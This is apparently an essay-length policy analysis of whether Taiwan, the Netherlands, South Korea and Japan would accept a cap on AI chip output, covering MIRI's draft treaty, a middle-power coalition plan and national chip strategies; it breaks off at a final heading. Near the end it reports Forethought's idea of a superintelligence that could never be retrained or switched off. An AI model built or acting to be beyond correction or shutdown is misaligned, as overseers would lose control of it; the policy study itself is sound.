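# Would Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan agree to a cap on AI chip output?

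## What a cap on AI chip output would ask of four states

Artificial intelligence (AI) chips are processors built to train and run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. A leading model needs thousands of these chips working together. According to *Building the Pause Button*, OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on 25,000 Nvidia chips that cost about $10,000 each. PauseAI, which published the guide, campaigns for an international halt to the most powerful AI.

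People who think AI could soon escape human control see AI chips as the easiest place to slow it down. Software is hard to police because it spreads by copying, whereas chips come from a small number of factories. In a *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), gives this as its reason for focusing on hardware. Some of the resulting proposals include an output cap, an agreed limit on how many AI chips, or how much AI computing power, factories may make in a given period.

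Nearly all AI chips depend on firms in four places: TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and a group of tool and material makers in Japan. A worldwide cap would need the cooperation of all four governments, whatever the United States and China agreed between themselves. It is unclear whether the four would agree, because no one has yet asked them, as far as the public record shows.

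### From wafer to finished chip

An AI chip begins as a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. The main makers are Shin-Etsu and Sumco of Japan and Siltronic of Germany. A machine, most likely Japanese, coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. Japanese firms (JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu) also dominate photoresist, and the only important foreign rival PauseAI lists is DuPont of the United States.

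The coated wafer goes into a lithography machine, which projects the circuit pattern onto it. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML is the only company that builds EUV machines. The newest type costs up to $400 million, according to *Geopolitics & The Chip Wars* (2026), an unsigned online guide to the industry. ASML depends on the German firm Zeiss for its mirrors and probably could not get them elsewhere.

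All this happens inside a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, and for AI chips the fab nearly always belongs to TSMC. The full text of MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), puts TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips (the type used as an AI chip's main processor) at around 90%. Most AI chips are made with one generation of TSMC's technology, the five-nanometre process, which perhaps only two or three plants can run.

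The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, which is very fast memory made of stacked chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron make almost all HBM, also using ASML's machines. A packaging plant then joins the processor and the HBM stacks into one unit. Most of the world's chip packaging happens in China, South-East Asia and Mexico, according to *Pax Silica*, a study by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank. AI chips need a more difficult kind of packaging, which TSMC calls CoWoS, and most of that work happens in Taiwan. The finished chip goes to the firm that designed it, which is usually American.

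All the figures below except ASML's come from a February set of shares by country on closelooknet (2026), an unsigned website. It is the fullest recent set.

| State | What it supplies | Share of world supply |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Machines that coat wafers with photoresist | 88% |
| Japan | EUV masks, which carry the circuit pattern | 91% |
| Japan | Wafer machining (grinding and cutting) | 95% |
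| Netherlands | EUV machines | 100% |
| Taiwan | Chips on leading-edge processes (below seven nanometres) | 92% |
| Taiwan | Fabrication of AI chips | 83% |
| Taiwan | CoWoS packaging | about 75% |
| South Korea | HBM | 88% |

An unsigned website is weak evidence for such exact percentages, though other estimates are close. *Foundries*, a chapter of the online book The Machine Behind AI, estimates that TSMC makes 92% of AI chips at seven nanometres and below. This may exceed the 83% for Taiwan partly because TSMC has built or is building fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany, and chips made there count toward the company's share but not Taiwan's. Closelooknet forecasts that Taiwan's share of AI chip fabrication will slip to about 75% by 2030.

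The four states would also have different things to cap. Taiwan and South Korea make the parts of AI chips, which inspectors could count because an AI chip is easy to recognise by its large HBM capacity. Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals are also used to make phone and laptop chips, so the Netherlands and Japan would have little at home that is clearly an AI product. They would have to control who gets new tools and materials, and accept fewer orders if capped chipmakers stopped building fabs.

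China is partly outside this chain. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes seven-nanometre chips without EUV machines, though PauseAI reports that many are faulty. The four chip states could therefore cap most of the world's output but not China's, which is one reason the proposals all start from a deal between the United States and China.

### Tracking, export controls, caps and bans

Writers on AI policy often run together four measures that would cost the chip states very different amounts.

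Tracking production means keeping a record of every AI chip from the fab to the data centre, without limiting how many are made. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, relies heavily on it. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and put off superintelligence until 2040. The target is to track 98.5% of chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news digest from July. Chip factories would register with the government and accept inspections, much as makers of addictive medicines do in the United States. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an Astral Codex Ten post defending the plan, guesses that this would raise chip prices by a few per cent. Plan A does have a cap-and-trade scheme in reserve, but for phone and computer chips, in case their production heads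 towards twice today's level.

An export control limits who may buy a product by requiring a licence to sell it to certain buyers abroad. In March 2026 the US Commerce Department had a draft rule that would have required American permission for virtually all AI chip exports, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The department withdrew the draft within days, as Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026) reported. Even under that rule, TSMC could have made as many chips as it could sell to approved customers.

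The American rule of 15 January 2026 looks more like a cap, but it limits sales to China rather than total output. It allows exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, in volumes up to half of what goes to American customers. The limit therefore rises with American sales: in a hypothetical case where those doubled from 2 million to 4 million chips, the limit for China would rise from 1 million to 2 million.

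An output cap limits the manufacturer, no matter who buys the chips. Its effect depends on whether it counts chips or computing power. If it counted chips, designers would make each chip bigger and faster. Scher and colleagues measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, after a 2023 Nvidia chip that performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers (990 × 16 gives its official performance rating of 15,840). For example, a cap of one million H100-equivalents would permit a million H100s, or 250,000 chips that are each four times as fast. So under a fixed cap on computing power, TSMC would make fewer chips each time Nvidia improved its designs.

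A cap set above what the fabs can make would require nobody to give anything up, but the fabs currently have little spare capacity. In May, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) found that company leaders name manufacturing capacity for AI chips as the main limit on new computing power. Renting an H100 also costs more today than it did several years ago. Any cap below current output would take away chips that buyers are already waiting for.

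A full stop goes further: no new AI chips at all, with or without the destruction of those that exist.

The phrase "compute cap" adds to the confusion. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an older draft that Andrea Miotti co-wrote, uses it to mean a ban on developing AI systems with more than a certain amount of computing, which would let fabs keep making chips as before.

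### What the proposals contain

The MIRI draft of November 2025 has the most detailed clauses on chip production. It mainly bans large training runs, and it covers chips because inspectors can find and count them. Under Article VI, a new technical body would monitor each AI chip from the fabrication of its HBM and logic parts, through testing and packaging, to installation in a declared data centre. Production would continue except at plants where tracking is not feasible or not yet in place, and could resume there once the technical body approved the arrangements.

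Under paragraph 7 of the same article, an Executive Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". The limits are meant to prevent a country from stockpiling chips, leaving the agreement and building a superintelligence before anyone could react. They are supposed to leave room for replacing old chips and modestly expanding approved uses. If, for illustration, the world had 20 million AI chips that each lasted five years, replacement would take 4 million a year and 5% growth would take another million, so the cap would be 5 million. The burden would depend on how many chips the fabs would otherwise have made.

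At first, only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council, and they would decide by consensus. The Council could invite other member states to its discussions and later admit some of them. A chip state that joined at the start would be agreeing to a cap that the United States and China would set later, without its vote.

Two other clauses might worry the chip states more than the cap. Sales of AI chips between members would normally go through, but any sale of equipment for making them would need the council's consensus, so an ASML machine sold to TSMC would need both American and Chinese approval. Article VIII also lists advances in AI chip fabrication and the design of faster AI chips as restricted research, which the technical body could supervise or ban. TSMC's next process and SK Hynix's next generation of HBM would very probably be covered. These states owe their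 position to their technical lead, and a research freeze would erode that lead, while a cap on output would not.

MIRI's drafters also suggest a harsher option: governments could ban all new AI chips if monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. They prefer monitoring because a ban would lose the value of chips in harmless uses. This passage appears in the notes to an earlier version, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and again in the November text.

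Some advocates want to end production altogether. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), a LessWrong forum post dated 2 April, David Scott Krueger calls for getting rid of both advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He wants governments to buy out the companies, pay people who hand in chips, and monitor former staff so that nobody restarts the work in secret. He thinks it would be "easy enough" to close the plants if governments want to, since the main ones are in the United States or allied places, and he names Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany. He does not mention South Korea or Japan. He also does not specify what would happen to a TSMC line that also makes phone chips, though he predicts that consumers would give up little except AI.

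No government appears to have proposed any of this. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that two American legislators, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI, with prison terms of up to 20 years. A bill from two legislators to pause AI development falls well short of an administration's offer to limit chipmaking. In the same month, President Trump rejected a slowdown because he said America must stay ahead of China, while Xi Jinping promoted a Chinese-led open-source AI network, according to Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second, and that Washington should be ready to threaten a squeeze on trade to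 get a mutual deal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published their proposed agreement in a conference volume in July and wrote that the political will for it still did not exist.

Pax Silica, the one recent chip pact that involves all four states, aims to secure the supply of AI chips rather than limit it. The United States launched the non-binding declaration in December 2025. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are members, and Taiwan is a guest. Ten more countries signed in June 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

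### What would count as consent

A government consents to a cap when it signs the agreement, writes the limit into domestic law and makes its firms comply. It can do one of these without the others.

The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan regularly sign treaties, but Taiwan's participation would be harder to arrange because most governments do not recognise it as a state and China claims it. Scher and colleagues take a solution from nuclear arms control. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Taiwan could make a similar declaration instead of signing a chip agreement.

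A treaty binds states rather than companies such as TSMC, so each of the four states would need a domestic law before it could order a fab to turn away a customer. After joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States passed a law in 1998 to apply the rules to its own firms. It also amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

For a company to comply, its managers would have to let inspectors into its plants, report true figures and refuse orders above the quota. A company could also obey the cap at home and expand abroad, as TSMC could at its plants in Arizona.

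Acquiescence is compliance under threat, and the chip states have some history of it. The Elcano Royal Institute notes that they have accepted a large part of Washington's conditions on chip trade with China. ASML stopped selling its advanced machines there, and South Korean firms held back memory sales and upgrades to their Chinese plants after direct American pressure. Part of that pressure comes from the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or software. These episodes are only a partial guide to a cap because they concerned who could buy, not how much firms could make. But they show that firms can follow a rule for years even if their governments didn't want it.

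Whether a state agrees willingly or gives in to a threat matters because MIRI's halt might have to last for decades, and a state that gives in has every reason to do the minimum and to stop when the threat weakens. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once they understand the danger, with security and access to AI infrastructure as inducements and sanctions for those who hold out. They also list as a benefit of membership that a country could make chips "without a protective response from other states". To Taiwan's government, that would sound much like a threat. The practical test is whether a government would keep the cap in force after the pressure had gone.

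## The case that the four states would agree

Nobody seems to have argued at length that these four states in particular would accept an output cap. The case that they would has to be drawn from two plans for preventing superintelligence, which differ on who would move first. MIRI's drafters expect the four to follow the United States and China. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that middle powers (states with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match either superpower) act first and make the superpowers follow.

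### Following Washington and Beijing

MIRI argues that a halt only works if it covers every country. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and no one else did, the next contender would take perhaps a couple of years. The United States and China would therefore want every country to join. Scher and colleagues think the two could get nearly all of them to do so, given their influence and their lead in AI, even if some governments were reluctant.

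The inducements they mention, security and access to AI infrastructure, were not designed with chip states in mind. Taiwan and South Korea depend on American designs and models, but they already make the hardware, so permission to keep making it would matter more to them. Under Article I of the draft, only members may own or run chip factories that could, if unsupervised, help produce superintelligence. Under Article VI, members should normally refuse to sell chipmaking equipment to non-members.

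Those two rules would put strong pressure on the four states because they supply one another. If the Netherlands joined and Taiwan stayed out, ASML could no longer sell TSMC new machines. If Japan joined as well, TSMC would also lose its main source of wafer-coating machines. Once one or two states had signed, the others would have little choice but to follow, so the United States and China might only need to persuade the most willing.

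The four states would also have less bargaining power than usual. Chip states normally get leverage by threatening to stop deliveries, but a coalition that wants fewer AI chips would fear that less than a government trying to win an AI race does. The coalition would still have some reason to fear it, because it would need chips for phones, cars and weapons, as well as replacements for the AI chips in approved data centres.

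The treaty would also benefit the incumbent companies. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) warns that tracking new chips would become much harder if production spread beyond today's few plants. Scher and colleagues therefore advise governments to keep advanced chipmaking within a small group of countries. This would protect TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML from new competitors, though the treaty would also limit their sales.

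MIRI does not rule out harsher methods. Barnett thinks that pressure, or even "the threat of force", could be enough to deal with a few states that refused to comply. He is referring to states with untracked chips, but an unmonitored TSMC fab would worry the coalition at least as much. Such pressure could well make the four states comply. The case that they would agree willingly, though, rests on the other half of MIRI's theory, that governments will join because they have come to fear superintelligence themselves.

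### A seat on the council and the price of leaving

How much a chip state would give up depends on whether it ever joins the United States and China on the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues expect that the council may later admit states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development", and the Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC, seem to be the best examples. But they also want to keep membership small so that the council can act quickly. MIRI's summary describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" American and Chinese.

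A seat on the council would be very valuable. The council decides by consensus, so a South Korean member could block any cap. This gives the two founders a good reason to keep South Korea out. The notes to the draft leave membership to negotiation, based on the advantages each state brings. A chip state's advantage is greatest before it signs, when the superpowers still need its factories inside the system, so a prudent government would ask for a seat then.

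A member without a council seat has very little protection. The council can amend the agreement by its own consensus, and the amendment binds everyone. Other members may send recommendations, but the council may ignore them. They would at least not have to pay, since the council's members fund the regular budget. Taiwan might not even have the right to be heard, because the council may invite only parties to its debates, and Taiwan, which would probably adhere by declaration, might not count as one. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, yet it could end up following rules that Beijing helps to write, with no formal say in them.

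A member can leave on twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During those months, it must make sure that it cannot build dangerous AI afterwards. Article XV requires it to transfer its large clusters of AI chips and other "ASI-enabling assets" to council-approved control outside its territory, or to make them permanently inoperable. The draft gives advanced chipmaking equipment as an example of such an asset.

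The draft defines advanced chips as anything made on a 28-nanometre process or better, which includes many ordinary chips for phones, cars and routers as well as AI chips. Taken literally, the clause would let Taiwan leave only by shipping out or destroying most of the machinery in TSMC's modern fabs. South Korea would lose its advanced memory plants. The Netherlands has few such fabs, but ASML's unsold machines would surely count, and it is unclear whether the factory that builds them would.

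The United States and China would be under the same obligation, but they would sit on the council that approves where the equipment goes, and neither depends on chip fabs as heavily as Taiwan does. A country that left could also still face sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military attack if there were credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice to withdraw. They go further because North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. That reasoning is sound for a danger that a single country could unleash. But a government that cannot leave without dismantling its main industry has to treat signing as permanent, so it would probably demand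 much more in return or wait to see who else joins.

The terms are open to change, since the drafters call their text illustrative and say they are not experts in international law. They also list other ways to discourage withdrawal, including AI chips with locks that need continued approval from several countries, and placing important AI infrastructure in third countries that could seize it. Either option would be easier for the chip states to accept. Taiwan and South Korea could build the locks into the chips they make, and Japan or the Netherlands might want to host the data centres.

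### Where the US–China talks stand

All of this assumes a deal between Washington and Beijing, and there isn't one. The two governments agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, but the Associated Press found no major breakthroughs (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

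President Trump, who rejected a slowdown that same month, also said at the summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails, as ChinaTechNews noted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article covers a speech on 10 November in which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a planned dialogue where the two sides would compare methods for testing advanced models before release, discuss how to keep human judgment in command, and warn each other of serious incidents. A second article on the speech, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

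Bessent called the talks a dialogue on "superintelligence", but the Trump administration now uses that word for AI in general. The name does not mean that the two governments are discussing a ban on AI far more capable than humans.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November, and agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither government has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Washington was tightening a ban on Chinese companies at the same time.

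MIRI did not expect the two countries to go straight to a treaty, and the appendix to its draft lays out stages that are useful for measuring progress. In the first, the superpowers jointly renounce certain uses of AI and begin tracking chips at home. In the second, they open secure channels between officials and notify each other of large training runs. They do not negotiate on monitoring chip production until the third. The Shenzhen statement resembles part of the first stage, and the incident channel resembles part of the second. Neither government has announced anything about tracking chips or notifying the other of training runs.

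Opinions differ on whether the talks can go much further. In July, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy argued in *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) that the major powers are beginning to agree on the most catastrophic dangers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), an October paper, is more cautious. It compares plans for international control of superintelligence with the American plans of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority, and finds some of the same obstacles. One of its main concerns is that states may not accept enough monitoring to verify an agreement.

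These talks have therefore not yet produced anything for the chip states to respond to, so they do not show that the four would refuse. MIRI's claim is conditional, and the condition could be met quickly if an AI disaster frightened both leaders. If it were met, I would expect most of the four to comply within a few years. Taiwan would be the hardest case because it would have to accept Chinese authority over its largest industry.

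### A coalition of middle powers

The rival paper proposes acting without waiting for the superpowers. It builds on *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which predicts that access to the best AI will eventually decide nearly everything in world politics. Once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI also improves it fastest, so its lead can only grow. Middle powers cannot win this race, and they cannot stop it on their own.

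They are left with what the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", which means allying with a superpower and hoping that it respects their sovereignty after it gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. This works only if the superpower wins the race, keeps its AI under control and then respects its ally's sovereignty. If the chances of these are, purely for illustration, 60%, 80% and 80%, the ally's chance of coming out well is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 38%. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away, or that American protection would survive it, will put the odds much higher.

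US allies have already experienced the effects of depending on American AI. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, a US export-control directive in June 2026 required the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

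The paper proposes a binding agreement among middle powers. Members would accept a verification system like the one in MIRI's draft, including its article on chip production, and so would accept that chip output might be capped. They would also control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of non-members' AI services. If a non-member continued dangerous research, members would escalate penalties in agreed steps, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

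Members would take each step together, so no single country would face all the retaliation. The harm from staying out would grow as more countries joined. Eventually one superpower might find that it could badly hurt the other by joining, and the last holdout would face the rest of the world.

### Would the four reach the threshold?

None of this would start until the signatories accounted for at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. The shares below are approximate and based on 2025 figures, with GDP at market exchange rates.

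| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| The four chip states | 7% | 3% |
| The four and the rest of the EU | 24% | 8% |
| The four, the rest of the EU and India | 28% | 26% |
| Needed | 20% | 20% |

The four states alone would fall far short of both the GDP and population thresholds. With the whole EU they would pass on GDP, though only just if GDP were adjusted for price differences between countries. They would still be about a billion people short of the population threshold, and Britain, Canada and Australia would add fewer than 150 million. India alone could close the gap. Otherwise it would take several very large countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together.

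The chip states could not bring the agreement into force even with all of Europe behind them. But a coalition that met both thresholds without them would have little to withhold that an AI company needs. The population rule also helps a nervous government in Seoul or The Hague, which could sign early and have no obligations until India or several other large countries had signed too.

### Acting against a protector

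The paper's hardest proposal for the chip states is to apply their export controls to the United States. American firms design most AI chips, so an embargo on non-members would cost TSMC and SK Hynix nearly all their AI business until Washington gave in. An output cap would at least let them keep selling up to the limit.

The United States also protects all four, through formal alliances with Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands and through arms sales and a deliberately vague commitment to Taiwan. It could press them one at a time and reward the first to defect. Sharing the losses from retaliation does not solve this, since a member that defects early avoids them altogether. Heavy penalties for defectors might help, but they would have to outweigh the loss of American protection. Washington also has economic weapons, including the foreign direct product rule, which already covers some foreign-made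 chipmaking equipment, according to Brookings.

Self-defence is the least believable part of the plan for these states. None of the four has nuclear weapons, and three host American troops. If Taiwan claimed a right to attack Chinese AI laboratories, it would give Beijing a pretext for war.

Other advice to middle powers conflicts with a cap. Forethought, a research group on the transition to advanced AI, suggests that they build up industries such as semiconductors, because these complement powerful AI and give their owners leverage. A government that took this advice would want more fabs. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, describes the option of committing fully to one superpower's AI systems in return for guaranteed access and security, which is close to the Vassal's Wager. The Dutch moved partway towards this when they aligned their export controls with Washington's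 after the negotiations of 2022–2024.

The paper's defenders can reply that the wager looks sensible only to governments that do not expect superintelligence soon. A cabinet that thought an American victory would end its country's independence, or everyone's life, would have little reason to protect the alliance. That reply is fair, but it makes the case depend on what governments believe about superintelligence. It also leaves little time to act, because the paper warns that superpowers that think victory is near may tolerate even complete economic isolation.

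A more modest step would avoid most of these difficulties. The four states could promise, without threatening the United States or China, to accept a cap if both countries did. They would give up little today, and the promise would remove one excuse for not negotiating.

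## The case that they would refuse, or agree only for a price

Since late 2025, the four governments have told their voters and allies that they mean to keep or extend their place in chipmaking. Even a conditional promise to accept a cap would go against that. Many of these leaders were courting investors or Washington when they spoke, so their speeches are weak evidence of how they would answer a formal request for a cap, and the money their governments have committed is stronger evidence.

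### Governments that want more output

A cap would disrupt South Korea's plans the most. In June 2026 President Lee Jae Myung announced chip and AI projects worth more than $576 billion, according to The Financial Express' *South Korea unveils 576 billion AI chip investment*. Samsung and SK Hynix will each build two new fab sites in the south-west, and the industry minister said the country would double its output of DRAM, the memory stacked to make HBM, within five years. Lee asked for "overwhelming production capacity" and defended the south-western hub as a "national survival strategy". About 85% of the region's voters backed him in 2025, so a cap that stopped those fabs would hurt his own supporters first.

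The Korean government has also begun to plan around income from chips. AMRO (2026), which monitors the economies of East and South-East Asia, estimates that chips and their suppliers make up 7–8% of Korea's GDP. In *Opening Remarks by President Lee Jae Myung at the Press Conference*, Lee (2026) promised to work out how best to use the surplus tax revenue from the industry. Under a cap on AI chips, Korean fabs could still make memory for laptops and phones, so Korea could meet part of the DRAM target. But Lee wants the new capacity mainly for the AI era.

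Japan is trying to catch up with its rivals. In March the government set a target of 40 trillion yen (about $250 billion) in annual sales of Japanese-made chips by 2040 (Yamazaki, Reuters). Sales are now about 8 trillion yen, so they would have to grow by roughly 12% a year. In her *Policy Speech by Prime Minister TAKAICHI Sanae to the 221st Session* (2026), Prime Minister Takaichi told parliament that Japan needed "strategic autonomy and indispensability". She also criticised countries that use their control of upstream materials to coerce others. She probably had Chinese rare earths in mind, but an embargo on Japanese photoresist, which the middle-power coalition might demand against non-members, would be the same kind of act.

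The Dutch position leaves more room for a cap. In *Toespraak MP Jetten bij Next Gen The Hague Security Conference* (2026), Prime Minister Jetten argued that Europe could not leave the race for leadership in AI and chips to China and a few American companies. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June partly to keep its leading role in the industry, according to the Dutch government's *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026).

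Meanwhile the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was lobbying against the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would let Washington restrict allies' sales of chipmaking tools if those allies did not tighten their own rules. Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament that every country decides its own export controls. In Washington he said that "cooperation by force" would be undesirable, according to Euronext's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. He was objecting to American orders, so his objection would not apply to a treaty the Netherlands had negotiated itself. Jetten pointed out in his speech that Article 90 of the Dutch constitution obliges the government to promote the international legal order. If the Dutch refused, they would probably do so more to protect ASML's sales than on principle.

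President Lai Ching-te said in September that Taiwan keeps its promises to supply the world (Taipei Times, *Taiwan's chip prowess built on democracy, Lai says*, 2026). In October he said that the world would rely on Taiwan more and more as AI demand grew (Focus Taiwan, *AI demand highlights Taiwan's semiconductor capabilities*, 2026). Deputy Foreign Minister Francois Wu had earlier told reporters that Taiwan would keep making the "most advanced" chips at home and remain "indispensable" (Taipei Times, 2025).

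South Korean and Japanese leaders also use the word "indispensable", but this part of the case for refusal has a gap. A country is indispensable when nobody else can make what it makes, whatever the quantity. If a cap cut every producer's output in the same proportion, TSMC would be as hard to replace as before. The cap would still mean less growth, fewer jobs and fewer new fabs. That would be the main objection in Seoul, while Taipei would worry most about war.

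### The silicon shield

The silicon shield is the idea that the world's need for Taiwan's chips deters an attack on the island. Proponents think that China hesitates to attack because a war would cut off chips its own industry uses, and that the United States has a reason to defend Taiwan because the US economy needs Taiwan's chips.

Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, now appeals mostly to American self-interest. In a *Foreign Affairs* article in November, he called Taiwan an "indispensable" partner in the AI contest with China, according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). Lin (2026), in *Why Taiwan Holds the Key to the U.S.–China AI Superpower Race*, had argued in June that the whole AI industry collapses if any layer is missing.

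Some Americans agree with Lin. A *Wall Street Journal* article that CNAS (2026) excerpted describes Taiwan as the "factory floor" for American leadership in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* recommends that Washington use its dependence to make a business case for stability, both at home and with Beijing. Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 partners in Taiwan.

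China has less and less to lose, though. American export controls keep most leading-edge Taiwanese chips out of the country, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that Chinese regulators are considering a rule to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign chipmakers, including TSMC. If the shield works at all, that is now mainly because American AI companies want more chips than they can get. A cap would limit what those companies could buy, and Taiwan would accept it partly at the request of the country that threatens to invade. This is the strongest argument any of the four states has for refusing, and money alone would not overcome it.

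How much of its shield Taiwan lost would depend on which factories cut output. Suppose, for illustration, that Taiwan made 80 units of AI chips and Arizona 20. A cap of 50 units, shared in proportion to current output, would leave Taiwan with 40, still 80% of the total. If Washington insisted on running Arizona at full capacity, Taiwan would be left with 30, or 60%.

Critics doubt that the silicon shield protects Taiwan even at full output. In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) note that America's narrow lead in AI depends on Taiwanese chips. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to pull away for good, an attack would let them take the island and cut off the chips at the same time. They would also have a reason to hurry, because an attack would do less damage to American AI once TSMC's Arizona plants could operate without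 Taiwan, which is unlikely before 2030. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add that politics will still matter most to Beijing, and that Chinese leaders may not think the United States is close to pulling away.

By their argument, Taiwan has a security reason to want a cap. If a cap bound both superpowers and covered China's own fabs, Beijing would be less afraid of falling behind and so have less reason to strike. The Council on Foreign Relations, however, thinks Beijing's claim to Taiwan has little to do with chips, since China wanted the island long before the AI race. If that is right, a cap would have little effect on Beijing, and Taiwan would mainly have to worry about losing American interest.

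Dependence on Taiwan also gives friendly countries a reason to move production elsewhere. Trump says Taiwan "stole" the American chip industry, and he expects the United States to account for half of chipmaking by 2029. TSMC has committed $265 billion to Arizona, and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has said companies that don't make chips in America will face tariffs. Tien Wu, chief operating officer of the chip-packaging company ASE, agreed at a trade show in September that Taiwanese firms had to expand abroad, saying "I don't think we have a choice," according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026).

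Taiwan's government said in July that it would work to keep TSMC's most advanced technology at home (Focus Taiwan, 2026), and shortages of labour and water may delay the company's American plants. Still, if the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry is shrinking anyway, the security it would lose by accepting a cap gets smaller each year. A cap might also slow TSMC's move to Arizona, since companies have less reason to build new fabs if they cannot sell more AI chips.

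Goldstein (2026) argues in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that guarding TSMC's plants cannot justify a war with China, and that the company's American investment may come to look like a "large bribe". The Taipei Times (2026) noted in June that Trump has suggested delivery of a major arms package could depend on relations with Beijing. Taiwan therefore cannot count on American protection even while its fabs run at full capacity. Its leaders are more likely to refuse to give up their one advantage without a firmer promise of protection than to conclude that they have little to lose from a cap.

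### Helping the United States for a price

Forethought has the most developed plan for turning that kind of advantage into promises, though the plan was not written with a cap in mind. Forethought expects American companies to build superintelligence, probably in American data centres, and thinks the United States might then produce about 99% of world output. Middle powers have one strong source of leverage, which is that the United States may need their help to beat China.

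In the first stage, they would use their role in chip supply to bargain for access to American AI. They would keep supplying chips and back American foreign policy. In return, their companies would get the best AI on the same commercial terms as American firms, and their armed forces would get comparable access. To make cutting off that access expensive, they would host data centres, use American AI heavily and buy large stakes in the companies that make it.

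The allies would back this with a threat to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this is far outside what politicians now discuss, but argues that the United States has little reason to keep its word if its allies have no alternative. Much later, the allies might also demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access.

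The second stage applies if the United States is heading for total dominance anyway. Middle powers would first ask for a pause in AI development. Forethought thinks the United States may refuse, because a pause has major downsides if the risk of losing control of AI is low, and it would only postpone superintelligence. Middle powers would then demand a superintelligence designed to refuse any order to attack or subjugate them. Forethought acknowledges that this arrangement would be binding only if the United States could never retrain the system or switch it off. Verifying that would mean showing that no combination of people and other AIs could ever overpower it.

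### Whether the same bargain could buy a cap

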